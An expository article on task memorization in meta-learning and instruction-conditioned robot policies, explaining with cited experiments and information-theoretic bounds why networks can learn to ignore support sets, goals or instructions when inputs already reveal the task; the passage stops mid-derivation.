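# Task memorization when training tasks are not mutually exclusive

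## Learning many tasks with one network

Task memorization is a failure that can arise when a single neural network learns many tasks. Such a network usually receives an input, such as a photograph or a robot's camera view, and a *task context*, which specifies what to do with the input. The context may be a few labelled examples, a record of earlier attempts, a goal or a written instruction. In some training data, the input alone reveals the task. The network can then fit every training task without using the context, and the failure appears only on a new task that cannot be identified without the context. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) identified and formalized the problem in networks that learn from a few examples. Researchers who train robots to follow instructions have since encountered it too.

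Most machine learning aims at one task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Testing it on new photographs of cats and dogs shows whether it learned the distinction or only memorized its training images, but not whether it could separate cats from horses. Ten photographs per animal are far too few to train a second network from scratch for the new task, but both tasks involve finding the animal, picking out its ears and nose, and following its outline. *Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, trains a network on many related tasks so that its weights hold what the tasks have in common and a new task needs only a few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) observes that this in effect treats whole tasks as training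 examples.

### A few-shot task

Omniglot, a standard test bed, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. To build a task, the experimenter picks five characters at random, takes one drawing of each, and gives each drawing a different label from 0 to 4. These five labelled drawings are the *support set*. The network must then label another drawing of one of the five characters, called the *query*. A task with five classes and one labelled example of each is called "5-way, 1-shot". Finn and colleagues drew their training tasks from 1,200 characters and their test tasks from the rest, so each test task used five characters that were absent from training, with one labelled drawing of each.

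A new drawing of a familiar character tests ordinary generalization, while a new character tests whether the network can learn from a support set. A network that has memorized its training tasks may do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, write every learner of this kind as a function of two inputs:

ŷ = f(support set, query)

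where ŷ is the predicted label. Nothing in that form obliges f to depend on both inputs.

### Two ways to use the support set

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, is the method that Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses the support set to change the network's weights. What it learns in training is a good set of starting weights, θ. For each training task, the algorithm measures the network's error L on the support set and moves the weights a small step downhill:

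θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The algorithm then runs the network with the adapted weights θ′ on queries from the same task. It adjusts the *starting* weights θ to reduce this post-step query error across a batch of tasks. On a new task, it only takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set and then makes predictions.

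Finn and colleagues' simplest demonstration used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height (amplitude) and horizontal shift (phase), and the support set was a handful of points on it. After adaptation, the network could trace the wave even across a half of the range that contained no support points, so it had learned what sine waves look like in general. They also trained a comparison network on all the waves pooled together and fine-tuned it on the same few points, but it failed. They attributed the failure to contradictory training data, since the same horizontal position had different heights in different tasks.

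A *conditional neural process* (CNP) keeps its weights fixed at test time and summarizes the support set as a vector. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) builds it from two networks. An encoder h maps each labelled example to a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ). The method averages these vectors into one vector r, whose size does not depend on the number of examples. A decoder g then uses r and the query x to make the prediction. In the curve-fitting experiments, r had 128 numbers and the decoder returned a mean and a variance, which indicated the prediction's uncertainty. In each training step, the researchers sampled a curve, used some of its points as the support set and scored the predictions at target points.

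For Omniglot, Garnelo and colleagues averaged the vectors within each class and joined the class averages end to end. The CNP reached 95.3% accuracy on 5-way, 1-shot tasks. MAML had reached 98.7%, though the two papers may have split the characters differently. Both methods can learn from a support set, but in both experiments the labels changed from task to task. Garnelo and colleagues chose the classes again at each training step and numbered them arbitrarily.

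The support set can end up having little or no effect in both learners. MAML uses it in the gradient step, but the starting weights may already solve every training task, which leaves that step almost nothing to correct. A CNP encodes it in r, but the decoder may predict well from the query alone, without using r.

### Goals, instructions and earlier trials

In reinforcement learning, the network is a *policy* that maps the current state of the world to an action, and training increases the reward that its actions collect. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained one to push a box across a table with a simulated robot arm. At every time step, the policy received the positions of the gripper, the box and the target. The target stayed fixed during each episode (one attempt from start to finish),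 but the researchers randomized both it and the box's starting position across episodes, so the policy had to get the target from its goal input. In a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions, the instruction takes the place of the target position.

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, the agent is not told the goal. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must walk to an unknown point on its edge. It has to try directions, see what reward it gets and do better in the next episode. The task context is the record of earlier trials. Finn and colleagues ran a similar test with MAML. Their agent observed only its position in a square, and a gradient step computed from the rewards of its first attempts directed it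 towards the hidden goal.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, kept the record in memory instead. Their policy was a recurrent network, which has an internal state that persists from step to step. At each step it received the new state, the last action, the reward and a flag that marked the end of an episode. Its memory carried over between episodes on the same task and reset when a new task began. In one test, a maze kept the same layout and target for several episodes, so the best plan was to explore in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. Duan and colleagues argue that such training forces the agent to use what it has seen, as long as different tasks need different strategies.

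Beck and colleagues distinguish meta-reinforcement learning from the easier problem of multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a true description of the task and has nothing to find out. A problem arises when a designer supplies a description but still expects the agent to learn from trials. In her lecture *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, Finn gives the example of a robot that practises closing a drawer, hammering and stacking, and is told the goal each time. The robot can then ignore the trials, but it may not cope with "close box", a goal absent from training.

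### Mutually exclusive tasks

These cases all depend on whether the tasks are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single function of the query or state alone can solve them all. In an example from Rajendran and colleagues, the right output in task 1 is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and task 2 swaps the labels. Any fixed rule that gets task 1 right gets task 2 wrong, so the network needs the support set to tell which label a dog should have. If dogs are 0 and cats are 1 in every task, one ordinary classifier solves them all and the support set is redundant.

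Whether tasks are mutually exclusive depends as much on what the input contains as on the tasks themselves. Suppose we add a task number to the query, so that the network receives "dog, task 1" or "dog, task 2". The labels still swap between tasks, but a single function can now solve both. It outputs 0 for dogs and 1 for cats in task 1, and the reverse in task 2. The support set is redundant again, and would help only with a task outside the training set.

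Yin and colleagues ran this experiment with sine waves of 20 amplitudes, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 4, all with the same phase. Without the amplitude in the input, the tasks conflict, because the right answer at the peak of the wave is 0.1 in one task and 4 in another. A network that ignored the support set could do no better than predict the average wave, with a mean squared error of about 0.7. Both MAML and the CNP learned to use the support set and handled new amplitudes well. The researchers then changed only the input, adding a label for the amplitude, a row of 20 digits with a single 1 marking the right one. Now one function fits every training task, since the network need only store 20 amplitudes and look up the right one. Both methods learned this solution and did poorly on amplitudes between the 20.

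In every setting, the test is therefore whether, once the task context is removed, one function of the remaining inputs could still fit all the training tasks.

| Setting | Task context | What remains | One function still fits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot classification | Labelled support set | Query | Each class keeps the same label in every task |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Goal | State | Each state occurs with only one goal |
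| Meta-reinforcement learning | Earlier trials and rewards | Current state, and any goal in the input | The state or the stated goal reveals the task |
| Instructed robot | Written instruction | Camera images | Each scene occurs with only one instruction |

If no single function can solve all the training tasks without the context, a network that ignores the context cannot reach a low training error. If such a function exists, the network can learn it, but a function that uses the context may fit the same data equally well, and the training tasks alone give no basis for preferring either. Ignoring the context is harmful when the network faces new tasks, but Finn notes in her lecture that it does no harm if the network will only ever see the classes it was trained on.

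### Measuring the context in bits

The deletion test gives a yes or a no, and a lot of real data falls somewhere in between. Information theory offers a finer scale. The *entropy* of a goal g measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(g) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of each goal and the sum runs over all of them. Take a robot with two goals, "open the drawer" and "pick up the cup", each of which comes up half the time. Then H(g) is 1 bit, the content of one yes-or-no answer. *Conditional entropy*, H(g | s), is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains for someone who can see the scene s. If every scene contains both a drawer and a cup, and a coin toss picks the goal, the scene gives nothing away and H(g | s) is still 1 bit. If the drawer and the cup never appear together, and the goal always concerns the object in view, H(g | s) is zero. The goal is then *identifiable*: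 anyone can read it off the scene.

*Conditional mutual information* brings in the robot's action, a:

I(a; g | s) = H(g | s) − H(g | a, s)

This is how much the action reveals about the goal to someone who already knows the scene. The measure is symmetric, so it is also how much the goal reveals about the action given the scene. When the drawer and the cup are both in view, a policy that follows its goal reaches for the object the goal specifies. An observer can infer the goal from the reach, so H(g | a, s) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a policy always reaches for the drawer, its action reveals nothing about the goal, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. This policy also fails in half of its episodes, so the problem is visible in the training error.

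If the drawer and the cup are in separate scenes, H(g | s) is zero. The mutual information can never exceed H(g | s), so it is also zero for every policy. A policy that uses the goal and one that uses only the scene behave identically on this data, so their errors on it can't distinguish them. If both objects are in view but another feature of the scene, such as the camera angle, predicts the goal 90% of the time, H(g | s) is about 0.47 bits. A policy that ignores the goal then succeeds in 90% of episodes, and only the remaining 10% provide a training signal to use the goal.

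Uncertainty about the goal does not guarantee that a policy's actions depend on it. "Pick up the cup" and "bring me the cup" begin with the same reach, so even a policy that follows instructions perfectly has zero mutual information between goal and action at that moment, whatever the value of H(g | s). Duan and colleagues' argument accounts for this case with the condition that different tasks must need different strategies.

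The same arithmetic applies to few-shot labels. If the dog and cat labels swap in half of the tasks, a picture of a dog leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its label, which the support set removes. Shuffling labels is the usual way to make few-shot tasks conflict. In a 5-way task, it leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty, while fixed labels leave none. Noise also makes the answer uncertain, so the count should include only the uncertainty that the context can remove. Yin and colleagues, for example, added a little random error to each point of their sine waves, which no support set could predict.

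For robots that follow instructions, this entropy is often close to zero. *LangForce* (2026) applies the same inequality to an instruction ℓ and a camera image v instead of a goal and a state, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v), and concludes that ordinary imitation of demonstrations cannot teach a robot to depend on language when the image already determines the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) traces the low entropy to how robot datasets are collected. Each demonstration yields many video frames but only one instruction, so most frames are paired almost exclusively with one instruction. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open it or to close it. When the drawer is visibly shut, it can only be opened, so the image may leave no uncertainty about the instruction.

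## What counts as task memorization

The entropy of a label or an instruction is a property of the training data. It shows whether a network could fit its tasks without the context, but a network trained on such data may have learned to use the context anyway. To find out, we have to look at its predictions. Yin and colleagues define *complete memorization* as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0

where x* is the query, ŷ* is the network's prediction, D is the support set and θ stands for the weights that the network learned in training. In words, someone who knows the query and the weights learns nothing more about the prediction by looking at the support set.

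Ignoring the support set does no harm if the support set has nothing to add. Memorization becomes a problem, according to Yin and colleagues, when

I(y*; D | x*) ≫ I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ)

where y* is the correct answer. The left side is how much the support set reveals about the correct answer, beyond what the query reveals. The right side is how much the support set influences the network's prediction. Take a 20-way Omniglot task with unfamiliar characters. A drawing gives no clue to which of the 20 labels the experimenter chose for its character, so the support set can supply up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A network that has completely memorized its training tasks uses none of them.

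Both quantities are averages over a collection of tasks, so they depend on which tasks are included. If each training query belongs to only one task, the right side is zero on the training data even for a network that uses the support set perfectly, just as it was for every policy when the drawer and the cup were in separate scenes. Practical tests for memorization therefore remove the support set, replace it with a wrong one, or use new tasks that the query does not identify, because only then do such a network's predictions differ from those of a memorizing one.

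### Orientation, sine waves and prescriptions

Yin and colleagues built one of their tests from 65 three-dimensional models of objects such as aeroplanes and sofas, with 50 for training and 15 for testing. They rendered 100 greyscale images of each object, rotated at random on a table. Each object is a task in which the network must predict how far the object has turned from a reference pose, which differs from object to object. The support set contains 15 images with their angles, and the network predicts the angles in 15 others. With only 50 training objects, a network can learn to recognize each one and store its reference pose, so that it no longer needs the support set. It does need the support set for a new object, because the query image doesn't reveal the reference pose.

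With the angles rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the mean squared error on the test objects was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for the CNP. If the angles cover the scale evenly, a network that always answered 5 would score about 8.3, so the CNP did no better than a fixed guess. MAML's error corresponds to a typical miss of 2.3 units, or about 84 degrees if ten units make a full turn. Memorization may not explain all of MAML's error. The original runs used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and when Rajendran and colleagues switched it off, the error fell to 3.74. They concluded that the penalty had kept the network from fitting its training data properly.

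The sine-wave experiment shows the difference between the two methods more clearly. At test time, the true amplitude ranged from 0.1 to 4, and the researchers set the amplitude label in the input at random, so the wave's height could be inferred only from the support set. The CNP predicted the wave that matched the label, regardless of the support points. Its error was 0.91 and 0.92 in the two test settings, worse than the roughly 0.7 it could have achieved by always predicting the average wave. MAML's error was 0.46 and 0.13.

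Yin and colleagues say in their main text that both methods converged to complete memorization, but they note in the appendix that MAML did use the support set on this test. MAML's starting weights already fit the training tasks, so the gradient step barely changes them there, but they fit a new task's support set badly, so the gradient is large and the weights change. MAML can therefore still learn something from a support set after memorizing its training tasks, though it adapts slowly. A CNP cannot do this, because it can use the support set only in ways it learned during training.

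The third example is a thought experiment about a system that recommends medication. Each patient is a task, the current symptoms are the query, and the record of how the patient responded to earlier prescriptions is the support set. The labels can't be shuffled, because a prescription has to suit the symptoms. The system could learn to identify its training patients and store what works for each. Its recommendations for these patients would be excellent, but for a new patient it would rely on the symptoms alone and ignore the medical history. Yin and colleagues point out that it would then do no better than an ordinary network trained on all the patients' pooled data. The failure would be harder to notice than in the orientation test, because symptoms alone allow a reasonable guess.

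### Ordinary overfitting and learner overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a network stores individual training images and does badly on new images of the same objects. But a network that has memorized the orientation tasks does well on such images, because the reference pose it stored for each object works for every view of that object. Yin and colleagues describe this as memorizing functions rather than labels. Testing on held-out images of the training objects therefore will not reveal task memorization, so the validation set has to consist of objects the network has never seen.

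Remedies for ordinary overfitting did not solve the problem either. Weight decay lowered the CNP's orientation error from 8.48 to 6.86. Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, lowered it to 7.73. Both errors are still close to that of a fixed guess.

In a 2020 blog post, Yin and colleagues compare a memorizing network to a student who has seen every type of problem so often that he can do the homework without going to class. He gets stuck on a new type of problem because he has never had to learn from a lesson.

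Rajendran and colleagues use the term *learner overfitting* for a network that uses the support set successfully on its training tasks but cannot do the same on new ones. For instance, it might match queries to support images by features that separate the training classes but not the new ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, compare this to ordinary overfitting, with whole tasks in place of single examples. Learner overfitting can occur even if the tasks are mutually exclusive, because conflicting labels force a network to use its support sets but do not ensure that it can use unfamiliar ones. The inequality above does not detect the problem, since a prediction can depend heavily on the support set and still be wrong.

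### Pre-update accuracy

In MAML, an experimenter can tell the two failures apart by running the starting weights on queries from the training tasks before any gradient step on the support set. The share of correct answers is the *pre-update accuracy*. If it is high, the weights already contain the answers, but if it is near chance and rises steeply after the gradient steps, the improvement comes from the support set.

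Yin and colleagues measured task memorization on a version of Omniglot in which each character had a permanent label from 1 to 20. Each label was shared by 60 of the 1,200 training characters, and every task contained one character per label. A single classifier that sorts the 1,200 characters into 20 groups can therefore solve all the training tasks, and MAML learned such a classifier. On 20-way, 1-shot tasks, its pre-update accuracy was 99.2%, so adapting to the support set could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point. On new characters, its accuracy after adaptation was only 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

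They did the same with MiniImageNet, a harder collection of photographs with 64 training classes, this time with five permanent labels. The table gives MAML's results without any remedy.

| Fixed-label test | Chance | Pre-update accuracy, training tasks | Accuracy after adaptation, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way, 1-shot | 5% | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way, 5-shot | 5% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
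| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 1-shot | 20% | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 5-shot | 20% | 21.0% | 41.6% |

The 1-shot results are clear cases of memorization. The 45.1% for 5-shot Omniglot is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 38.9 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to any single network's result.

Models trained with fixed labels can memorize their tasks, but they don't always do so. Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on 5-way, 1-shot Omniglot tasks with fixed labels, stopped training early, and reached 98.1% on new characters, compared with 98.7% when they shuffled the labels. They suggest that with enough training data, a network can learn to generalize even when memorization would also fit the data. Their tasks had fewer classes than the 20-way tasks and always grouped the same characters together, so the comparison does not show what prevented the failure.

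The last row of the table is harder to explain. On 5-way, 5-shot MiniImageNet tasks, MAML's starting weights did barely better than chance, but after adaptation its accuracy on the training tasks was close to 100%. On new tasks it scored only 41.6%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 51.0% for a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each query the label of the most similar support image. MAML evidently relied heavily on the support sets, so complete memorization cannot explain why it did worse than the other two methods.

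Learner overfitting fits the numbers better. Rajendran and colleagues found both failures in 1-shot MiniImageNet tasks with fixed labels. One network had high pre-update accuracy, while another, which differed only in its random seed, improved sharply after the gradient steps but still did badly on new tasks. However, learner overfitting may not fully explain the 5-shot result. When Yin and colleagues penalized the information stored in the weights, accuracy on new tasks rose to 53.8%, although pre-update accuracy had been near chance all along. The penalty may also reduce learner overfitting, or the unpenalized network may have relied on stored information about its training tasks in a way that pre-update accuracy does not capture.

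### What pre-update accuracy can miss

Pre-update accuracy measures how well a network performs without a support set, but not what information it uses from the support set when it has one. A network may need the support set while using very little of the information in it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, documented such a case in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks on 12,800 classes of characters, obtained by flipping and rotating the Omniglot characters. Each class had a permanent label. Every training sequence showed two labelled characters followed by a query from the same class as one of them. The network could copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

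Singh and colleagues found that a trained network had stored which label belongs to which character and used the context only to see which labels were available. When they removed the query's class and its label from the context, accuracy dropped almost to chance, so this test alone would not have been enough to detect the memorization. When they put the correct label back but attached it to an unrelated character, accuracy was 98.7%, where chance was 50%. This change would not have helped a network that was learning from the labelled examples. When they swapped the labels of the two characters in the context, the network kept giving the label from training. This is not complete memorization as defined, because the context affects the network's predictions, but the network could no longer follow a new pairing of characters and labels, which a new task requires.

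*Task recognition* is a related phenomenon in large language models. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes it from *task learning*, in which the model learns a new input-label mapping from the examples in its prompt. Given a few film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", a model can recognize sentiment classification from its training and answer sensibly without learning how the reviews and labels are paired. The paper separates the two abilities by assigning the labels at random in one test and replacing them with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols in another. A model that only recognizes tasks still uses its context, but the context doesn't help it with a task it hasn't seen before.

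Pre-update accuracy is also less informative if training directly lowers it. TAML, a variant of MAML, encourages the starting weights to give every label the same probability. On 5-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, Yin and colleagues measured a pre-update accuracy of 6.7% for TAML, close to the 5% expected from guessing. But TAML reached only 67.9% on new characters, compared with 94.1% for their own penalty. Even when the output probabilities are equal, the earlier layers may still hold the training labels, and a gradient step could bring them out.

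High pre-update accuracy can also be misleading. A good prescribing system should do fairly well on symptoms alone, before it sees a patient's history, because symptoms are informative for new patients too. The accuracy is a warning sign only to the extent that it exceeds what the query alone would support on a new task.

Many networks, such as CNPs and language models, take in the context and the query in one pass. They have no pre-update stage, so researchers need other tests. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) compared the vectors in which a network summarizes different support sets. If these are nearly identical across tasks, the network has discarded what distinguishes the tasks. Distinct summaries are less conclusive, because the part of the network that makes the prediction may not use them. For MAML, they compared the adapted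 weights in the same way.

For networks that do adapt by gradient steps, *Improving Meta-learning for Low-resource Text Classification and Generation via Memory Imitation* (2022) compares the error before and after adaptation on both training tasks and new tasks. With MAML on Persona-Chat, a set of dialogues in which speakers have assigned personalities, the error differed only slightly before and after adaptation on both kinds of task. The support sets were therefore little help even on new tasks, where they were needed.

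Recent work on transformers tends to measure use of the context and use of stored associations separately. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests. The first presents new characters with freshly assigned labels, so the network can only get the answer from the context. The second uses training characters whose class is missing from the context, which leaves only the weights to supply the label. In networks trained on fixed labels, the score on the first test rose early in training, then declined as the score on the second improved. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares a network's predictions with a random context and with an empty one, and takes close agreement as a sign that the answers come from the weights. It also scores separately how much the network simply copies labels from the context. One weakness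 of such tests is that a network may never have seen an empty or scrambled context in training, so an odd response to one may not show how it behaves on normal inputs.

The most direct test is to give the network someone else's support set. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, in a setting like the prescription example but with users in place of patients. A language model with fixed weights read a user's past choices, wrote a short profile, and then predicted how that user would categorize a news article. They optimized the instruction for writing profiles across many users. On 30 validation users, the score used for this optimization differed by only 3.3 percentage points when profiles were based on another user's history instead of the right user's. They concluded that the optimization could not teach the system to adapt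 to individuals, because the score hardly depended on whose history was used.

With so few users, though, the test could have missed a real effect, as the confidence interval extended to almost 12 points. The histories did matter on 200 other users. With a hand-written instruction, accuracy was 74.5% with profiles from the user's own history, 66.5% with profiles from a random user's history, and 64.5% with no profile. This is therefore at most partial memorization. It shows why the wrong-history test is worth running during training as well as afterwards, since a system can benefit from its context even when the training score does little to reward using that context better.

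### When ignoring the context is harmless

Pan and colleagues treat memorization as a matter of degree. Every network of this kind combines what it has stored with what the support set contains, and the balance is a problem only if the network can no longer handle unseen tasks. Yin and colleagues' inequality leads to the same conclusion. If the query already determines the right answer wherever the network will be used, the left side is zero and memorization does no harm.

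In a robotics example, *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers divided long manipulation tasks into subgoals. The standard approach gives the policy its current subgoal at every step. They instead trained policies that never receive it and used the subgoals only in the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during training. Across their benchmarks, these policies matched or outperformed policies that received the subgoal, and the researchers conclude that providing it is often unnecessary. Their full method also changes how the critic learns, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding the subgoal. But a simpler version, which kept the usual critic and only withheld the subgoal from the policy, could also outperform the standard approach.

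The definition of a subgoal explains why so little was lost. In the sequential tasks, the current subgoal is the first one that the robot has not yet completed, and the state shows which ones it has completed. The state therefore determines the subgoal in both training and deployment, as long as the robot always follows the same sequence. If a user wanted the robot to stop halfway or do the steps in another order, the state would no longer determine what to do next, and a policy without a goal input could not select the right action.

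## Why training can settle on ignoring the context

The usual explanation for task memorization is an argument with four premises:

1. In the training data, the query or the state reveals the task.
2. A function that ignores the task context can therefore reach nearly the same training loss as one that uses it.
3. Gradient descent finds such a function.
4. That function fails on new tasks that require the context.

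Yin and colleagues made this argument about few-shot learning in 2019, and robotics researchers now make the same argument about instructions. The comparison of losses can be proved, but the evidence for the claim about gradient descent is experimental and mixed.

### The training data reveal the task

In few-shot experiments, this premise usually holds because of how the tasks are built, as with the permanent Omniglot labels and the 50 recognizable objects in the orientation test. A network benefits only if it can store the answers. With a million objects, the network might not have room for the reference poses and would need the support set again.

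For robots, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* assumes, without measuring it, that most video frames leave almost no doubt about the instruction, because demonstrations collected for different instructions rarely contain similar frames. This does not hold everywhere. *LangForce* points out that one part of the simulated benchmark LIBERO pairs the same arrangement of objects with several instructions.

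The uncertainty is hard to measure because it depends on how much detail the network can use. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether to demonstrate "open the drawer" or "pick up the cup" at the same table. Two demonstrations may still differ by a shadow or a few millimetres of camera position. A network that can memorize single frames could use these differences to recover the instruction, so H(g | s) is zero on the training set for that network, but 1 bit for a network that does not use them. The first network is overfitting in the ordinary sense. Task memorization needs a more stable clue, such as the presence of a drawer, that also works on new frames of the training tasks.

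### Ignoring the context costs little

The second premise follows from the formula for conditional mutual information. For an action a, a goal g and a state s, the formula subtracts H(g | a, s) from H(g | s). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so

I(a; g | s) ≤ H(g | s)

The mutual information also equals the amount by which the goal reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, g)

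These two entropies are the lowest losses that a policy can reach without and with the goal. To see why, suppose that training minimizes the average of −log₂ π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. This average equals H(a | s) plus a penalty for any mismatch between the policy's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the loss cannot fall below H(a | s). For a policy that also receives the goal, the floor is H(a | s, g). If we call the two floors L(s) and L(s, g), then

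0 ≤ L(s) − L(s, g) ≤ H(g | s)

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* derives this bound for camera images and instructions. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, repeats it. The bound also applies to few-shot learning if the query replaces the state and the task replaces the goal.

Take a robot dataset in which 5% of scenes allow two equally likely goals and the rest allow only one. The ambiguous scenes have 1 bit of uncertainty each, so

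H(g | s) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 bits

Ignoring the goal raises the average loss by at most 0.05 bits. The increase reaches 0.05 bits if the two goals always call for different actions, and is smaller if the actions overlap. Yet the policy is at chance in every ambiguous scene, because any action it takes serves the requested goal only half of the time. If it is otherwise perfect, it succeeds in 97.5% of training episodes, so few people would suspect that it ignores its goal.

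Training on individual frames can further reduce how much ignoring the context adds to the loss. Once the arm has moved towards the cup, its position reveals the goal, so only the earlier frames are ambiguous. If the state shows everything the robot has done so far, the actions in a whole episode can carry at most 1 bit of information about which of two goals the robot has. Over 100 frames, that averages at most 0.01 bits per frame in the ambiguous scenes and 0.0005 bits per frame across the dataset.

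The bound applies more narrowly than the argument suggests. It compares the best possible policies, so it doesn't show that a network of a given size can represent the function without the context. It also assumes a loss based on log-probabilities, while many robot policies train on squared error. Suppose two equally likely targets lie 40 cm apart and the policy must predict a single position. Without the goal, its best prediction is the midpoint, 20 cm from either target, for a squared error of 400 cm². If the targets were twice as far apart, the error would be four times as large, but the uncertainty about the goal would still be 1 bit. Training can therefore strongly favor using the goal even when ambiguity is rare.

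A small gap may matter in practice too. *LangForce* compares a policy trained without instructions to one trained with them, on two large collections of robot demonstrations. Their training losses were 0.13 and 0.08, respectively. The paper calls these comparable, but the loss without instructions is about 60% higher. Unless the difference is due to chance, the policy trained with instructions made some use of them.

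### Training can end in either function

In Yin and colleagues' orientation experiment, some runs ended in complete memorization, while others produced a network that inferred the reference pose from the support set. The result depended on the random starting weights and the random choice of training examples. In runs with a penalty on the information taken from the query image, it also depended on the learning rate.

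The memorizing runs had lower training loss. Among the runs with that penalty, those with lower training loss had higher error on new objects, so a researcher who chose the run with the lowest training loss would have chosen one that memorized the tasks.

This is consistent with the bound, under which the best policy with the context is never worse than the best one without it. The bound concerns the best policies, and a trained network need not reach the lowest loss possible for it. A network that uses the support set has to estimate the reference pose from 15 images, and its estimate will be slightly off, whereas a stored pose can be exact. Yin and colleagues give a more general reason. They split the training loss into several terms, and the only negative one is the information that the weights hold about the training tasks beyond the general rule behind the data. A network can therefore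 lower its loss by storing more about those tasks.

In the orientation experiment, whether training succeeded or failed depended on chance. When Rajendran and colleagues trained networks on MiniImageNet with fixed labels, the networks failed either way, and only the kind of failure, memorization or learner overfitting, depended on the random seed. Their accuracy on new 5-way, 1-shot tasks was 30.2%, compared with 20% for guessing.

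The outcome can also change during a single run. When Pan and colleagues trained MAML on 20-way, 1-shot Omniglot tasks with fixed labels, its accuracy on held-out characters first rose and then fell as the network memorized its training tasks. Accuracy on the test characters averaged 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, while Yin and colleagues measured 7.8% in a similar test. Both figures are poor, but the variation in Pan and colleagues' results suggests that some networks kept much more of their ability to use a support set than others.

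### The Omniglot exception

The clearest counterexample is a 5-way, 1-shot Omniglot experiment in which Rajendran and colleagues divided 1,200 training characters into permanent groups of five, making 240 tasks with fixed labels. One classifier could have solved all the tasks, so the first two premises held, but MAML did not settle on ignoring the context and reached 98.1% on new characters.

Early stopping may have helped. Rajendran and colleagues trained each network for 60,000 steps, tested it on held-out characters every 1,000 steps and kept the best version. A memorizing network does badly on characters it has never seen, so this procedure favours versions that use the support set. The result shows that training without conflicting labels can produce a network that uses the support set, but not that the network would keep using it as training continued. Early stopping cannot be the whole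 explanation, because the researchers used the same procedure on MiniImageNet, where accuracy was 30.2%. MiniImageNet has only 64 training classes, enough for 12 groups of five. The low accuracy fits their suggestion that a network can learn to generalize if it has enough training data, although photographs are also harder to classify than handwritten characters.

The exception also doesn't extend to every method trained on small Omniglot tasks. Pan and colleagues tried the 5-way, 1-shot format with a *memory-augmented neural network*, which reads the support set into a recurrent network instead of taking gradient steps. It scored 23% with fixed labels, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. However, it scored only 45% with shuffled labels, so it was a weak learner to begin with.

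The amount of information to memorize does not explain the pattern either. Storing one of five labels for each of 1,200 characters takes about 2,800 bits, and storing one of 20 labels takes about 5,200, yet MAML memorized in the 20-way tasks and not in the 5-way tasks. But using the support set is also easier with five labelled drawings than with 20, so the outcome may depend on how hard memorization is compared with using the context.

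### Which function is simpler?

Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, so one might expect training to settle on the simpler of two equally good solutions, but researchers disagree about which one is simpler. Yin and colleagues hold that the memorizing model is more complex, because its weights must contain everything needed to solve all the training tasks. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* calls the policy that ignores its instruction simpler, because it has one input fewer. Xu and colleagues agree, and infer from the policy's simplicity that gradient descent is biased towards it. The bound does not show this bias, because it concerns only the loss. The disagreement is not simply between fields, since Pan and colleagues, who work on few-shot learning, also describe a single function for all the tasks as the simplest solution.

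Yin and colleagues count the information stored in the weights, whereas the robotics papers count the inputs on which the function depends. A function can depend on fewer inputs and still need more storage, as in the sine-wave experiment. A memorizing network has to store 20 amplitudes, but a network that uses the support set needs only a method for finding the amplitude, such as dividing the height of a point by the height of a standard wave at the same position. With 2,000 amplitudes, the memorizing network would have to store 100 times as much, but the method would be the same.

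The number of tasks could therefore reconcile the two views. As a rough calculation, suppose it takes b bits to store each of K training tasks, and A bits to store a method for using the context. Memorization is then more compact when

bK < A

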